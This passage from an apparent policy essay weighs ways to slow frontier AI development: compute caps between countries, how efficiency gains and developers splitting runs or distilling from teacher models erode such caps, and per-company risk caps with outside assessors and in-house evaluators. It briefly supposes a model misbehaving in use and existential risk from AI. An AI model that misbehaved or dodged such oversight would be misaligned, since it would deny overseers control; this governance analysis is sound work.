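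Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research and when an updated model counts as a new one. For the estimate, Lifland generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. A waiting period also doesn't limit how much compute human researchers can use.

### Compute caps between countries

Lifland doubts that a slowdown in one country can last long enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years and the US lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, along the lines of two existing proposals, Plan A and Plan S. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while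 keeping its export controls.

A cap on training compute suits governments that distrust each other better than the other measures do. Inspectors can count chips and check how a data center uses them, while a limit on loss or test scores would require each side to let the other examine its best models.

Improvements in training efficiency weaken such a cap in two ways. A run at the cap produces a better model each year, and if governments lower the cap to compensate, they have to detect smaller runs. The table shows both effects for a hypothetical cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming that efficiency improves sixfold a year. The last column uses Heim and Koessler's figure for the Nvidia A100 and assumes that the chips run at full speed for twelve weeks.

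| Years after the agreement | Compute today's methods would need to match a run at the original cap | Cap that would hold capability steady | A100 chips needed to reach the lowered cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 4,400 |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 730 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 120 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10²² | 20 |

After three years, inspectors would be looking for a cluster that fits in a small room, so a cap on training runs alone would not hold for long.

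But the sixfold rate comes from years when companies had more and more compute for experiments, and an agreement could restrict that compute too. If it cut research compute to a tenth while research labor stayed the same, the yearly gain would fall from sixfold to about 1.9-fold by Tadepalli's formula. Over three years, efficiency would improve about sevenfold instead of 216-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that better methods help less in small runs than in large ones. These calculations are rough, but they suggest that an agreement is much more likely to work if it limits the total compute for AI research as well as the size of each run.

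Such an agreement would also need to add up all the compute behind a model. Otherwise a developer could stop training just below the cap and continue in a "new" run, or train a small model on the answers of an existing teacher model. In a related argument for acting in one country first, AI Futures Project says that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill from and fewer advanced methods to steal.

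### Rules for the developer

Nicholas Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely assumed that more pretraining was the path to more advanced AI. If companies turned to other methods, such as longer reasoning at inference, those laws could become less effective. Caputo wrote when progress in pretraining seemed to be stalling, and it has since improved quickly. But the argument doesn't depend on pretraining stalling, because other methods can also raise capability, as OpenAI's advance from GPT-4o to o3 showed.

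One response is to regulate the company instead of each model. A developer's duties would then cover its experiments, unreleased models, reinforcement learning and internal use of AI, regardless of which matters most. Amodei proposes that companies assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

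AI Futures Project describes a stricter version, in which the government caps the risk from each company. Several outside assessors would estimate the danger from the company's operations over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. In the group's example, the cap is about 1% existential risk per company per month, which adds up to about 40% in 17 months for three companies with independent risks. The group calls this enormously high, and contrasts it with US aviation rules that allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It chose the cap because it thinks racing at full speed could be worse, with a 75% risk in the same example.

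A limit on risk would reward a company for choosing a safer design, removing a misbehaving model from use, or slowing down when that made its work safer. A limit set as a fixed share of research compute would reward none of these. AI Futures Project also expects a fixed share to gain most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when time is worth less.

But nobody can measure existential risk the way an auditor counts chip-hours. Companies would press assessors for lower risk estimates, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. AI Futures Project called a well-run version of this system ideal but has since argued that it is not the right way to slow development now. Lifland prefers caps on research compute but agrees that the government should have the power to block dangerous models.

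A rule for developers also has to define which developers it covers. A small company could become dangerous if it obtained a leading model's weights or training methods, and a revenue test like California's would not cover it. Regulators would need some way to notice such a company, and they might first do so through its compute use, its models' test scores or a report from a cloud provider.
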